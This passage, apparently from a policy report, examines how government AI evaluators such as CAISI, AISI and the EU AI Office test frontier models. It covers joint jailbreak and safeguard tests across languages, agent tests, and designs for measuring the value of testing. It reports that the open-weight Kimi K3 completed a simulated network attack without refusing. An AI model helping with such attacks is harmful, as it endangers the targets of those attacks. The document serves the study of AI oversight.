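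TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers ran only some of their evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and that the estimate of its overall ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do, so the comparison measures hacking ability rather than ease of misuse. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, and anyone can now download it.

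No agency appears to have publicly based a purchasing ban, an export rule or a decision on a model's release on one of these evaluations. CAISI's results could inform purchasing through its memorandum on evaluating AI in procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies (NIST). In Congress, Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the evaluation of V4 Pro. CAISI's clearest practical effect is still the repair of the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent, an American product.

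### What the joint exercises show

The AI Office represents the EU in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government evaluation bodies. The network's members ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, mainly to learn how to test models in comparable ways.

In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given.

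Singapore led the second joint test, in which the members tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an AI model graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human graders. Part of the difference between languages may come from the grading, because Telugu and French speakers may judge a borderline answer differently. The members concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for graders.

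The third exercise covered agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. Agents are particularly hard to compare because evaluators can grade either the outcome or the way the agent reached it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight. A check of the final booking may show success even though the agent made a serious mistake on the way. Two laboratories could therefore agree on what the agent did, yet one could pass it and the other fail it.

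These exercises do not establish a general figure for how far laboratories' results differ, but chance alone can produce a large gap. If two laboratories each give a model 100 different tasks of the same difficulty, and its true success rate is 50%, their results will differ by up to 14 percentage points in 95% of cases. Differences in method add to this variation. NIST acknowledges that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets.

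The AI Office should therefore not base a case against a developer on a single laboratory's score. A joint evaluation only partly solves this problem, because two institutes that use the same benchmark and set-up can make the same mistake. To catch it, a separate team would have to repeat the test with its own software. Only two of the ten languages tested, English and French, are among the EU's 24 official languages, so the exercise provides little evidence on whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Polish or Greek.

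### Voluntary and compulsory access

The strongest argument for legal power is that voluntary access can end when the evaluator needs it most. AISI lost its place in the testing of Mythos 5.1 and had no right to insist on access. A legal duty also prevents a developer from sharing its safest model and withholding a riskier one. OpenAI itself has called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that its motive may be partly commercial, since such rules would favour large companies that can afford to comply.

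CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and received unreleased models and versions without safeguards, despite having no power to demand them. The EU has that power, but there is no public sign that it has used it yet to gain access to a model.

But access in the United States may be less voluntary than it looks. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company has sued. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that the new scheme could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer that sells to the government, or fears it, has reasons to cooperate that a European regulator may not be able to offer. CAISI's success is therefore weak evidence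 that the AI Office could get the same access by asking.

The main argument against legal power is that developers will share less with a body that can punish them, but the evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI opened its safeguards to AISI, which has no power to fine it. Analysts in the Wall Street Journal report expected the new executive order to affect companies' release plans if the companies feared that security officials would find a model risky and slow its release. That scheme is voluntary, so the fear comes from what officials might do with the results.

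No one has compared what the same developer discloses to each kind of body. AISI and the AI Office could do so for models they both examine. Each would record the model versions, tools and internal documents it requested, what it received, and how long that took. If AISI regularly received more, and sooner, the concern about openness would be much stronger.

Legal authority may also protect an evaluation body from its own government. White House officials could halt CAISI's public reports with an instruction, and companies that wanted the unit to continue could only lobby. A statute could require publication within a fixed time, with exceptions for flaws that attackers could still exploit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's outputs solely on trust in institutions, and the same reasoning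 applies to government tests that outsiders cannot read.

### The missing comparison

No study yet shows what would have happened without government testing. The leading American developers have all agreed to it, which leaves no comparison group of similar but untested frontier models. Chinese models are a poor substitute because their developers, safeguards and release methods also differ. Developers also run their own tests, so they might have found the same flaws soon afterwards without a government unit.

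Untested models may also benefit from government testing, because when AISI publishes a new way to break safeguards, every developer can use the finding. A comparison between tested and untested models would then understate the effect of the testing.

In principle, governments could measure the effect of testing by choosing at random which releases to test, but the study would take too long. Suppose that outsiders find a serious jailbreak within a month of release in 60% of untested models and 40% of tested ones. A study would need about 97 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 releases a year, that would take almost ten years, and the models and methods would have changed substantially by then. Governments would also be reluctant to leave a dangerous model untested for an experiment.

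A register of known flaws would be more practical. Before government testing starts, the developer would give an independent party a dated list of the flaws it already knows about. The testers would report each finding immediately, so the developer would not have to delay repairs. Comparing the findings with the list would show which were new.

The overlap between the lists also helps to estimate how many flaws both sides missed. Suppose the developer lists 30 flaws and the government finds 12, six of which are on the developer's list. The government found six of the developer's 30, or 20%. If it finds all flaws at that rate, its 12 are 20% of a total of about 60. The two sides found 36 different flaws, so about 24 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The estimate is probably too low here, because both sides are more likely to find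 the obvious flaws than the subtle ones.

The register would show what government testers discovered, but not whether their work reduced harm. To study that, evaluators could randomise which of a model's safeguards the government tests. If a model has 40 separate safeguards and the government has time to test only 20 before release, it could first test those that guard against the most dangerous risks, then choose among the rest by lot. A second team, which doesn't know which safeguards the government tested, would later attack all 40 and record how long each one held. Among the safeguards entered in the lottery, the difference between those tested and those not tested would estimate the effect of government testing on safeguard strength. The developer would have to agree not to move its own testers to the safeguards the government had skipped, or the difference would also reflect that shift.
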